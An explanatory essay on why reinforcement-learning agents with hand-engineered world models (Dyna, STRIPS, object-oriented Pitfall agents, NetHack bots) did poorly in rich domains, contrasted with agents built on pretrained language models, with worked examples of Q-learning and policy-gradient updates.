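# Why hand-engineered world models failed in complex reinforcement learning before large pretrained models

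## Reinforcement learning, world models and the question

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent is a program that observes an environment, acts in it, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A world model is anything the agent can query to predict the results of its actions. The agent can use it to test an action before taking it, which helps when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous.

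Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could use it to test alternatives and choose the best. RL researchers spent decades trying to give their agents something similar. They often succeeded in small, closed environments, but the results were mostly disappointing on the web, in the dungeon game NetHack and in the block-building game Minecraft. Agents built on large language models, which are networks first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, have since done far better. Researchers still disagree about why the older approach fell short. The disagreement matters because any explanation of what the old agents lacked is also a guess about what the new ones have and how capable it can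 make them.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent begins in cell 1 and has two actions, left and right. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other move gives a reward of 0. The agent starts without any of this information.

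The state is the part of the agent's situation that matters for its decision, which in the corridor is the cell number. The standard mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state and action together determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and the best policy in the corridor is to go right everywhere. A rollout is one complete attempt, real or simulated.

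Reward alone is a poor guide to action. Stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 gives a reward of 0, and so does stepping back to cell 1. The two moves differ only in what they make possible later, which a value function captures by estimating the total reward the agent can expect from some point onward. Most methods discount future rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer the agent has to wait for it. With a discount of 0.9 per step, going right is worth 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1. An agent that already had these numbers wouldn't need to look ahead, because it could compare its two actions in the current cell and take the one with the higher value.

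The trouble is that it has to estimate them. Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a, and corrects one entry after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it landed in, and γ is the discount. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. When outcomes depend on chance, α has to be small so that the entry averages over many tries. Nothing in the corridor depends on chance, so α can be 1, and the new entry is then the reward plus 0.9 times the best entry of the next cell.

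### Why reward spreads slowly

Every entry starts at 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction and moves at random. It takes 20 moves on average to reach cell 5, although four would be enough. Until the last move, each update computes 0 + 0.9 × 0 and changes nothing. When the agent finally steps from cell 4 into cell 5, the entry for going right from cell 4 becomes 1.

It has learned nothing else, so when it starts again in cell 1, it wanders among cells 1, 2 and 3 just as before. When it steps from cell 3 to cell 4, the update sets the entry for cell 3 to 0.9, because the entry for cell 4 is now 1. The third success raises the entry for cell 2 to 0.81, and the fourth raises the entry for cell 1 to 0.729. Each update uses only the entry for the next cell, so the effect of the reward spreads back one cell per attempt. A corridor four moves long therefore takes four successes,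 and one a hundred moves long would take a hundred.

Learning from experience alone in this way is called model-free. Some model-free methods reduce the problem by passing the reward back over several moves at once, but they then credit the detours along with the useful steps. A more basic problem, according to *High-accuracy model-based reinforcement learning, a survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2023), is that a model-free learner uses each sample of experience once to improve its policy and then discards it. Its sample efficiency, meaning how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill, is therefore low, and current experiments often run to millions of samples. Collecting that many samples on a robot wears out its joints, whereas in a video game it only uses electricity.

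### Dyna

Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, proposed a remedy in 1990. His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, a family of agents that learn a world model while they act and practice on it between real moves. The simplest form of Dyna repeats four steps.

1. Act. Pick an action in the current state, usually the one with the highest value and now and then a random one, and observe the reward and the next state.
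2. Update the values with this real step, using the rule above.
3. Update the model. Record that this action in this state led to that reward and that next state.
4. Plan. Pick a state and an action from the record, look up what followed, and apply the same rule as though the step had just happened. Do this k times, then return to step 1.

The model is only a list of remembered consequences, and planning means running the ordinary learning rule on entries from the list. The corridor shows how much this helps. Suppose the agent's first attempt goes straight from cell 1 to cell 5, so its model holds four steps. The real experience sets the entry for cell 4 to 1, as before. The agent then replays the remembered step from cell 3 to cell 4 and gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Replaying the step from 2 to 3 gives 0.81, and the step from 1 to 2 gives 0.729.

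| Value of going right, after one success | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without planning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With planning | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Three simulated steps are enough if they come in the right order. If the agent draws at random from its four memories, it needs twelve on average, because each of the three useful draws has a one-in-four chance of coming next. Either way, the agent takes no more steps in the real corridor before its second attempt, when it walks directly to the reward.

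Sutton's own test was a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for each real one, and averaged 100 runs of each. The agent with 100 simulated steps per real step had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without planning had a preferred direction in only one cell, the last before the goal, while the planning agent had worked out directions for a large part of the maze.

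Dyna plans in the background. To act, it looks up the best action in its table, so "no planning intervenes between perception and action", as Sutton wrote in his overview the following year, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. Other agents plan when they need to choose an action, as a chess program does when it searches ahead from the current position. In both cases, the agent can take back a simulated move and try another, which Plaat and colleagues point out it can't do with a real move. RL that learns or plans with a world model in either of these ways is model-based.

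Planning did not help the corridor agent before its first success. As long as every reward in the model is 0, simulated steps produce zeros just as real ones do. Dyna learns much more from a success once the agent has had one, but the agent still has to reach the first one by chance, and the wait for it can grow quickly. If a step left sends the agent all the way back to cell 1, the average wait for the first reward rises from 20 moves to 30. If that version of the corridor is twenty moves long, the wait is about two million moves.

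Sutton had a partial answer to this, an exploration bonus that grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action in a given state. Planning then spreads the bonus backward through the table exactly as it spreads reward, and the agent sets out for places it has neglected. The bonus also turned out to matter when the model went out of date. In one experiment Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze after 3,000 steps, and only the agent with the bonus ever found it. The others had a model that was accurate about the old route and silent about the new one, and nothing prompted them to look. (The bonus had a price. The agent that kept checking on neglected corners collected slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same.)

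Sutton acknowledged that the tables in his experiments were small enough for the agent to visit every state, and that the agent always had exact information about which state it was in. He regarded these as limits of the experiments, not of the architecture. That was a fair position in 1990, but it was not obvious how to overcome the limits. A task too large for a table needs a method that generalizes from the states the agent has visited to those it has not, and in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (1991) Sutton conceded that the methods then available for this "remain a significant limitation of the approach".

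### What "hand-engineered" can mean

People who say that hand-engineered world models failed may have any of three quite different things in mind.

In the simplest case, people write the rules. For the corridor, a programmer would write rules such as "a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4", and the agent would have nothing to learn about how the corridor works. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a model of this kind to answer questions about a simulated tabletop, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Quanta Magazine counts it among the handcrafted models that could not scale up to more realistic settings. Hand-written rules can also be perfect, as they are in any chess program, because people invented chess and know all its rules.

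In other systems, people choose only the vocabulary, the list of objects, properties and relations used to describe the world, and the agent learns the dynamics. A designer might decide that a state consists of facts such as "the door is locked" and "the agent holds the key", and leave the agent to learn which actions change which facts. Dyna is an example, although it looks like pure learning. Sutton's agents began with no information about where the walls or the goal were, but he had already divided their world into cells and made each cell perfectly recognizable, so the agents did not have to learn what to pay attention to.

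Sometimes people design only a neural network's architecture and training objective. The network starts with random weights and receives raw input, such as the pixels of a screen. It learns from the agent's own experience both how to describe the world and how to predict it, as in the systems Dreamer and MuZero. People do call such a model hand-engineered because of these design choices, but that stretches the term.

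An explanation of the failure can be right about one kind of hand-engineered world model and wrong about another. One explanation is that the designers left out most of the things that matter in the world. This applies directly to hand-written rules and hand-chosen vocabularies, which contain only what the designers put in. A hand-designed network could in principle develop a variable for anything in its input, so one has to explain why it did not. Another explanation is that the models made inaccurate predictions. This does not apply to a chess program's rules, but it applies strongly to a network trained on too little data. Much of the argument about world models is between people who are thinking of different systems.

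### Rich domains, concepts and priors

Three more terms need definitions tight enough to test claims against.

A rich domain is an environment with many kinds of objects, long tasks and rare rewards. One can check for these by counting the kinds of things whose behavior a competent player has to know, counting the actions a task takes, and measuring how often a random policy earns any reward. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monsters and items, many with peculiar effects on one another. To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to make a long series of tools, each with the help of the one before. Go has long games and a reward only at the end, but it isn't a rich domain, because its only objects are stones of two colors and its rules fit on a page. An RL program's mastery of Go is therefore weak evidence about what the same methods can do on the web.

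In a rich domain, any model an agent can hold will be an approximation. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed now defend a general form of this claim, called the "big world hypothesis". In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep revising its approximations for as long as it runs.

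A concept is an internal variable that stands for a recurring feature of the world and helps an agent make predictions in new situations. The corridor agent has no concepts, because its entry for cell 3 applies only to cell 3. In a second corridor with differently labeled cells, it would have to start again from zeros. An agent with an internal variable for "distance to the far end" could predict where the reward was likely to be as soon as it arrived.

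The part about new situations matters most in this definition, because good performance in familiar ones can come from something much simpler than a concept. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers from Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, which suggests that it had nothing like a map inside. It had apparently learned many local rules of thumb that agreed with the map as long as nothing changed. So a claim that an agent has a concept, or that an older agent lacked one, needs a test that departs from what the agent trained on. The same standard applies to pretrained models, which people often credit with a concept whenever they get something right.

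A prior is whatever an agent brings to a task before it receives its first reward. Hand-written rules, a vocabulary of objects and the weights of a pretrained network are all priors. Pretraining means training a network to predict large amounts of text, images or video before any RL. An agent that learns from scratch starts with random weights and no human data, but it still has a limited prior because somebody chose its sensors, actions and network architecture.

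In the corridor, a small prior takes the agent straight to the reward on its first attempt, which planning could not do. If the entries for "right" start at 0.1 instead of 0, a faint hint that right is the better direction, the agent needs four moves instead of an average of 20. A wrong hint would be worse than none. If the entries for "left" started at 0.1 instead, the agent would keep bumping into the wall of cell 1. Each bump would lower the entry by a tenth of its value, to 0.09, then 0.081 and so on, but never to 0, the value of the entry for "right", so the agent would never leave the cell without an occasional random move.

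### The question and four answers

Why did agents with hand-engineered world models achieve so little in complex domains, when agents that start from large pretrained models do much better? And what does the answer imply about how capable future agents can become?

Four explanations compete.

- The agents lacked concepts: acquiring those is most of the work in a rich domain, and shaping behavior afterwards is cheap.
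- The models were inaccurate, and planning led agents to exploit the errors.
- Human knowledge was the wrong thing to build in, because general methods that make use of growing computation win in the long run, as Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued.
- The agents needed a few structured concepts, such as objects and causes, from which they could have learned the rest quickly.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to different systems. But they imply different remedies for the older agents. Suppose one of those agents had unlimited access to a perfect simulator of NetHack. If inaccurate models were the main problem, the agent should have started to play well. If it lacked concepts, it should have kept playing badly, because exact predictions of the next screen are of little use to an agent that has to search blindly through thousands of moves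 for its first reward. On the view in *The Bitter Lesson*, the result would have depended mostly on how much computation the agent could spend on the simulator. If the agent needed a little more structure, it would have mattered a great deal whether the simulator represented the game as screens of characters or as monsters, doors and keys.

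## What hand-built models and early agents achieved in complex environments

### Written rules on a real robot

Early planning agents worked from a short list of hand-written rules, which was far from a perfect simulator. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described one such program, which planned for Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that drove between a few rooms and pushed boxes.

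Fikes and Nilsson used the phrase "world model" for a list of logical statements that are true at one moment, such as "box 1 is at A" and "the robot is at C". The part of STRIPS that makes predictions is a set of operators, one for each type of action. The operator for pushing box k from place m to place n has three parts:

- Preconditions: box k is at m, and the robot is at m.
- Statements to delete: box k is at m, and the robot is at m.
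- Statements to add: box k is at n, and the robot is at n.

Every other statement stays as it was. Suppose STRIPS has to plan how to get box 1 to B. It can't prove from the current statements that the box is at B, so it searches for an operator that would add that statement and finds the push from A to B. The push requires the robot to be at A, so STRIPS makes that a new goal and chooses the driving operator to achieve it. The plan is to drive from C to A and then push the box to B.

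None of this takes any training. If someone changes the goal, STRIPS makes a new plan from the same operators, while the corridor agent's table of values would be useless. But the operators contain only what people thought to write down. In this model a push always works, the box never catches on a doorframe, and nobody else moves it. The institute's staff kept the world close to the model by running Shakey in carefully lit rooms with plain walls, dark baseboards and large painted blocks.

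Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this arrangement hid the real problem. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers did the hard part themselves when they chose which few facts about a messy world their programs needed, and that the remaining search was easy by comparison. Brooks proposed doing without explicit models. A robot would look at the world whenever it needed information, because the world is always up to date, and would act through layers of simple reactions. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered the offices and collected empty soda cans.

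Brooks's diagnosis has held up better than his remedy. A robot's sensors can detect whether there is a can on the desk, but not the result of an action the robot hasn't taken. This limitation hardly matters for collecting cans, but it matters a great deal in NetHack, where eating the wrong thing can kill the character permanently.

### A vocabulary of objects in Pitfall

A designer can supply the vocabulary for describing an environment and let the agent learn the rules. In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) did this for Pitfall, a 1982 Atari game in which a man runs through a jungle past holes, logs and crocodiles.

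The agent started with a lot of help. A small program picked objects out of the screen image by color and sorted them into six types: man, hole, ladder, log, wall and tree. The agent received each object's position and size, and the direction the man faced. It could also check whether two objects touched, and on which side. It had seven actions, such as walking right or jumping left, but was not told what they did. Each action set off a fixed series of joystick commands.

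The agent learned which conditions affect an action by comparing cases. Diuk and colleagues explain the method with a simpler game, Taxi, in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. If driving east moves the taxi one cell whether or not there is a wall to its west, the agent drops the west wall from its rule for driving east. When the agent can't yet predict what an action will do, it assumes the best possible outcome, which gives it a reason to try the action.

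In Pitfall, the agent learned that moving right against a wall has no effect, that going up works on a ladder, and that a jump to the right carries the man 214 pixels, about a third of the screen. After 494 actions, it had found the best way across the first screen, a route of 94 actions. The Taxi results show that this efficiency came from representing objects, which let the agent learn what a wall does once instead of again in every location. On a grid of 25 cells, the agent needed 529 steps to find the best policy, while a similar algorithm that didn't represent objects needed 1,676. On a grid of 100 cells, they needed 821 and 19,866 steps.

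"Touching a wall" is a full concept because it lets the agent make predictions about walls it has never encountered. But Diuk and colleagues had to supply this concept by hand, and they had to add more for each new kind of interaction. The relations they used for Taxi couldn't describe a man stepping on and off a ladder in another game, so they added diagonal ones. They modeled only one of that game's 255 screens, and their algorithm could only handle games without chance. They hoped that later algorithms would learn the object types too. Ten years later, *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) extended the framework to tasks it previously couldn't learn efficiently. The agent applied what it had learned about one task's dynamics to another without further training, but it was tested only on Taxi and Sokoban, a box-pushing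 puzzle.

### The web, from pixels

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach in December 2016 with Universe, a platform that could turn any existing program into an RL environment without access to the program's internals. Agents received the screen's pixels and responded with keystrokes and mouse clicks. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the main product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem. Agents at the time were far from that. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure machine intelligence, pointed out in Scientific American (2016) that a network could learn to navigate a 3D maze and then be "completely lost" when the maze's color changed.

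The web tasks appeared as a separate benchmark. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, paid online workers to write questions that a person could answer on a real website and to demonstrate how. They saved the web traffic so that the sites would behave the same way for every agent. The agents first learned to imitate demonstrations and then practiced with RL. They managed a range of tasks, but the paper's own verdict, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes, was that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". (Andrej Karpathy has since said that the project came much too early.)

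Agents learning by trial and error had few successes to learn from, because random actions rarely complete a task. Suppose a booking form needs five correct clicks in order, with 20 things to click at each step. An agent that clicks at random gets all five right once in 3.2 million attempts on average. If it also has to type "Boston" by choosing among 26 letter keys, its chance of getting that word right is about one in 309 million. A person knows what kind of thing goes in a box labeled "From", but an agent with random weights can't even tell that the label and the box belong together.

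Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, describe the same problem, in which one mistake can ruin the whole sequence and learning stalls when the agent never finds a sequence that works. They used demonstrations to narrow the agent's choices, for instance to clicking a text box and then entering text. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) got further without demonstrations by training an agent on smaller, automatically generated instructions before the full ones. The agent reached 100% success on several difficult World of Bits tasks, on forms with up to 100 elements. "Failed" is therefore too strong for short tasks on a fixed set of pages, but none of these methods produced an agent that could handle an unfamiliar website.

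Agents that start from language models now use much the same interface on much longer tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent descends directly from the 2017 project, and its developers code-named the computer-use part "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The model's predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These agents also use far more computation than the 2017 ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does show that agents can complete tasks using a screen and mouse.

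### The NetHack Challenge

To win NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon about 50 levels deep, bring it back to the top and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Every game has a new dungeon, and a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition in 2021 for programs that play NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, counted 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions. Entrants could write a bot by hand, train a neural network or combine the two. Every agent had the full set of 113 keyboard actions and had to play a rotating set of characters, so it couldn't specialize in an easy one. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games. The organizers ranked agents by number of wins and then by median score. No agent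 came close to winning, so the ranking depended on median score.

Hand-written bots took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry was a hybrid, in which a network controlled fighting and hand-written code handled eating, exploring and packing. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the lead over neural agents at more than four times, presumably because it leaves out the hybrid. The neural agents had extensive training. A team from Kakao Brain, for example, trained separate networks for the five hardest character types, for 10 billion steps each.

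Part of the knowledge in AutoAscend's code was a world model in the strict sense. It calculated damage using NetHack's own code and data from a player-maintained wiki, and it simulated how the ray from a magic wand would bounce. The programmers also combined sequences of keystrokes into single actions, such as the three keystrokes needed to throw a dagger. AutoAscend also kept track of every level it had visited, including where the stairs led and how old each corpse was.

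Much of the rest was strategy. AutoAscend identified unknown items from their prices in shops. It would not hit a floating eye, a monster that paralyzes anyone who does. If it saw a monster while exploring, it switched to combat, and if the fight went badly, it switched to emergency healing. It ate safe, fresh corpses until full, ate rations if it was hungry and there were no such corpses, and prayed if it was about to faint and hadn't prayed in the last 500 turns. People had therefore written AutoAscend's policy as well as its model, so we can't tell from its victory how much the model contributed.

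Hambro and colleagues attribute the networks' defeat mainly to the difficulty of discovering strategies like these when there are many actions and few rewards. A designer can write a routine to find Minetown, a town in the dungeon, but a network has to discover by chance that going there helps, then credit the benefit to decisions it made thousands of steps earlier. They also note that nobody had a good way to give an RL agent the wiki's information about armor or monsters. One of the starter networks available to entrants spent much of its training stuck in the game's menus.

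### Where the bots stopped, and NetHack in 2026

AutoAscend's record score was still only a little above what the NetHack wiki calls a beginner's score. About one in 20 of its games with the Valkyrie, an easy character, passed 30,000 points, but the average winning game by a human scores 6.98 million. In about a third of AutoAscend's games, the character died after fainting from hunger, despite the food rules. Some bots kept weak characters on the first few levels, where the monsters are less dangerous but the food runs out. This was a sensible way to raise a median score, but it could not win the game. An older bot, BotHack, had won the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) attributes this mostly to an exploit that no longer works.

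Piterbarg and colleagues tried to get past this limit by training networks on AutoAscend's play. They modified the bot to record which strategy it was following at each moment, so that a network could learn the strategies along with the keystrokes. Their best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier purely neural agents when it learned only from recordings, and 25% higher when it could also practice in the game. It still scored below AutoAscend, and they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

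A language model has now won. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, gave GPT-6 Astra access to the game through a terminal, and on September 21 it ascended with a Valkyrie on its third attempt. It had open-book access to information about the game, including the source code. Kenny had spent months building an interface by hand for earlier models, in the belief that a perfect one was the way to win. Astra wrote its own, and Kenny never read the code. Someone still engineered the tools, in other words, but it was the agent. (Minecraft has gone the same way: four agents that wrote their own programs finished it in about 27 hours, as Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report.)

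Language models usually play worse than that win suggests. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin et al., 2026), six models with fixed weights played NetHack and revised their own notes and tools after every ten games. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. No other model averaged above 2,000, and two got worse.

| Player | NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Improved neural starter agent, 2021 | about 700 (mean) |
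| AutoAscend, 2021 | 5,300 (median) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026, after 40 rounds | about 420 (average) |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026, after 40 rounds | about 1,900 (average) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026, after 40 rounds | about 6,000 (average) |
| Human players, winning games only | 6.98 million (mean) |

The conditions differ too much for an exact ranking, and points are an imperfect measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low, and some researchers prefer to compare an agent's dungeon and experience levels with those in human games. Still, most of these models scored well below what a hand-written bot had scored five years earlier.

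A recent result comes close to the perfect-simulator experiment. Antithesis, a software-testing company, searches through possible games of NetHack from a given seed, the number that fixes the game's random events. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the search finds a winning path on nearly 80% of seeds within five minutes. This is a different task from playing a new game with one life, since the search can abandon a path that ends in death. Antithesis has worked on NetHack since its founding and had an exact model from the start, the game itself, so inaccurate predictions were evidently not what kept it from winning earlier. The wins came after capable AI agents began to write partial descriptions of what to do, which left the search to fill in the rest. The company's search tools also improved over the years, so the agents were not the only cause.

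Agents that learn from scratch have also improved, at least in simpler games. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a small network to collect 71% of the available reward in Craftax, a dungeon game built for RL research. Training took 20 billion steps, or more than 600 years of play at one step per second.

### What failed, and against what

| What people designed | Where it worked | Where it fell short | What did better |
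|---|---|---|---|
| The rules (STRIPS, AutoAscend) | Prepared rooms; the upper levels of NetHack | Situations nobody had written rules for | In NetHack, a language model that wrote its own tools |
| The vocabulary (the Pitfall agent) | Taxi and one screen of Pitfall | Did not reach a rich domain | No direct comparison |
| Only the network and its inputs (web and NetHack agents) | Short web tasks | Long tasks with rare rewards | People on the web; hand-written bots in NetHack |

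"Failed" describes the neural networks best, and most of them had no world model. The web agents and the networks that NetHack entrants started from were all model-free. AutoAscend, which used a hand-written model, outperformed the NetHack networks. It failed only in that it couldn't finish the game, and no other agent could in 2021 either. These results don't include learned world models such as Dreamer's, so they aren't evidence against that approach.

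No simple explanation fits all of these results. Planning on inaccurate models can't be why the neural NetHack agents lost, because they did no such planning. Ten billion steps of training did not make up for the knowledge that people had written into the bots by hand. This counts against the view that computation beats hand-written knowledge, although *The Bitter Lesson* makes that claim about the long run. A lack of concepts would explain the 2021 results well, but not the poor scores of 2026. Kenny observes that a language model can describe a monster's abilities well and then fail to use that knowledge when it meets the monster. If behavior is easy to shape once an agent has the concepts, most current models should play NetHack much better than they do.

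## The view that agents lacked concepts

On this view, an agent in a rich domain must acquire the concepts that matter there, such as "corpse" and "paralysis" in NetHack or "required field" on a web form, and learn which actions earn rewards. Acquiring the concepts takes nearly all the effort. Until the agent has them, it acts at random and hardly ever earns a reward to learn from, but after that it needs few rewards to learn what to do. Supporters of this view say that the hand-engineered world models meant to help contained too few of these concepts.

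The idea is older than agents built on language models. In the 2000s, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others found that a deep network learned to classify things better if it had first learned the structure of unlabeled data. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, made the general point at the 2016 NeurIPS conference by comparing kinds of learning to parts of a cake, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Learning without labels or rewards was the bulk of the cake, learning from labeled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry. OpenAI released Universe the same month, so the field had not agreed on these proportions.

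For years, language model training also fitted LeCun's proportions, with developers using most of their computation for pretraining and comparatively little to turn the result into an assistant. That evidence has weakened since 2024, because companies now put far more computation into RL.

### Representations first

Andrej Karpathy came to this view after trying the alternative in World of Bits. What the web agents of that time lacked, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), was "power of representation in the neural network". Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks they have no choice about the order: "you have to get the representations first". (Karpathy was also gloomy about the agents of the day, but reversed that opinion within two months, as the podcaster Robert Wiblin points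 out. The argument about representations doesn't depend on it.)

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion in the essay *The Second Half* (2025). Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers spent decades on algorithms and treated the other two as fixed. OpenAI then put its effort into environments such as Universe, but skill in one domain didn't carry over to another. Yao concludes that agents had lacked priors, which can come from training unrelated to RL, and that the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

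Yao's own early work complicates this theory. In 2019, Yao began building CALM, an agent for text-based games, on top of OpenAI's new language model, GPT-2. CALM had a pretrained prior and its games consisted entirely of text, so it should have been a good case for the theory. It still needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't transfer to new ones.

GPT-2 was tiny by current standards and may have had too few concepts. Yao instead argues that people do well at an unfamiliar game because they can think before they act. A player can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that there may be one in a locked chest. CALM could only pick commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1".

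By the standards of classical RL, letting an agent think is a bad idea, because thoughts don't affect the game and there is no limit to how many an agent could have. Yao compares them to empty boxes. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars, a random pick is worth half a million on average, but adding endless empty boxes brings that down to nothing. A pretrained model tends to produce useful thoughts rather than random ones because it was trained on a vast number of thoughts that people wrote down while making decisions. Yao admits to not fully understanding why this works so well.

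So Yao's position is that agents needed both concepts and a way to apply them to decisions, and reasoning in words provides one. Reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because the language models that describe a NetHack monster correctly and then mishandle it do reason before they act.

### How a language model becomes an RL agent

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is already a policy in the RL sense, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and probabilities set by pretraining.

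Developers usually train such a model in stages. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* gives the conventional order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict examples of good responses. Alignment typically uses RL with rewards based on people's preferences. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses similar methods, but a program checks the result and supplies the reward.

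To act on the web, the model needs software that turns web pages into text, though many newer agents also take in screenshots. When the model writes a command such as "click Save", the software carries it out and adds the new page to the text. The model can write out its reasoning before the command. This doesn't change the web page, but it changes the agent's state, because the model reads that reasoning before it picks the command.

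One round of training then goes as follows.

1. Give the model a task and sample a group of rollouts, say eight. They differ because the program draws tokens at random.
2. Score each rollout. In RLVR, a program checks the result, for example by looking up whether the right entry is in a database, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
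4. Adjust the network's weights to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The last step is a policy-gradient update. In a simple form, it is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t}), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Here θ is the weights, G is the number of rollouts, and η is the step size. The reward of rollout i is r_i, the group's average reward is r̄, and A_i is the advantage. The model wrote token y_{i,t} at position t, and x_{i,t} is all the text before it. The term with ∇ is the direction to change the weights to make that token more probable. Current methods add refinements, such as a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

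Suppose the model has nearly finished an expense claim. It can save the form immediately or attach the receipt first, which it does 25% of the time. The checking program accepts only claims with a receipt. Two of the eight rollouts succeed, so the average reward is 0.25, each success has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If the scores for these two options were the network's only weights, one update with η = 1 would raise the chance of attaching the receipt from 25% to 33%. The tokens for the date are the same in all eight rollouts, so they get two pushes of 0.75 and six of −0.25, which cancel out.

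If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing, just as in the corridor before the first success. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the underlying difference is that pretraining fits a fixed body of outside text, while RL learns from the model's own output. This kind of update can therefore reinforce only what the model has already sampled.

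None of this involves a separate world model, so the training is model-free by the usual definition. Decades of work on world models thus gave way to a method that doesn't require one. But the network may still contain a world model, learned in pretraining. Before it chooses an action, it can predict the result by writing "if I save now, the claim will come back because there is no receipt".

### What pretraining supplies on one web task

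In the talk *Language Agents*, Yao used an expense-claim form as an example of useful digital work that software still did poorly. Suppose an agent has to fill in the form for a cab ride in Boston. The receipt is for $43, the employee paid in cash, and the company is American.

| Field on the form | Right entry | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expense type | Ground transportation | A cab ride is a kind of ground transportation |
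| Payment type | Cash/out of pocket | The employee paid, and wants the money back |
| Currency | US dollars | "$" on a Boston receipt doesn't mean Canadian dollars |
| Domestic or international? | Domestic | Boston is in the United States |

Suppose the form has eight fields with ten possible entries each. An agent that picks entries at random fills in the whole form correctly about once in 100 million attempts, and it must also find the button that saves the claim. A pretrained model that gets each field right 90% of the time fills in the whole form correctly 43% of the time before any RL training. Even a model that gets each field right only half the time succeeds about once in 256 attempts, which is often enough for RL to start working.

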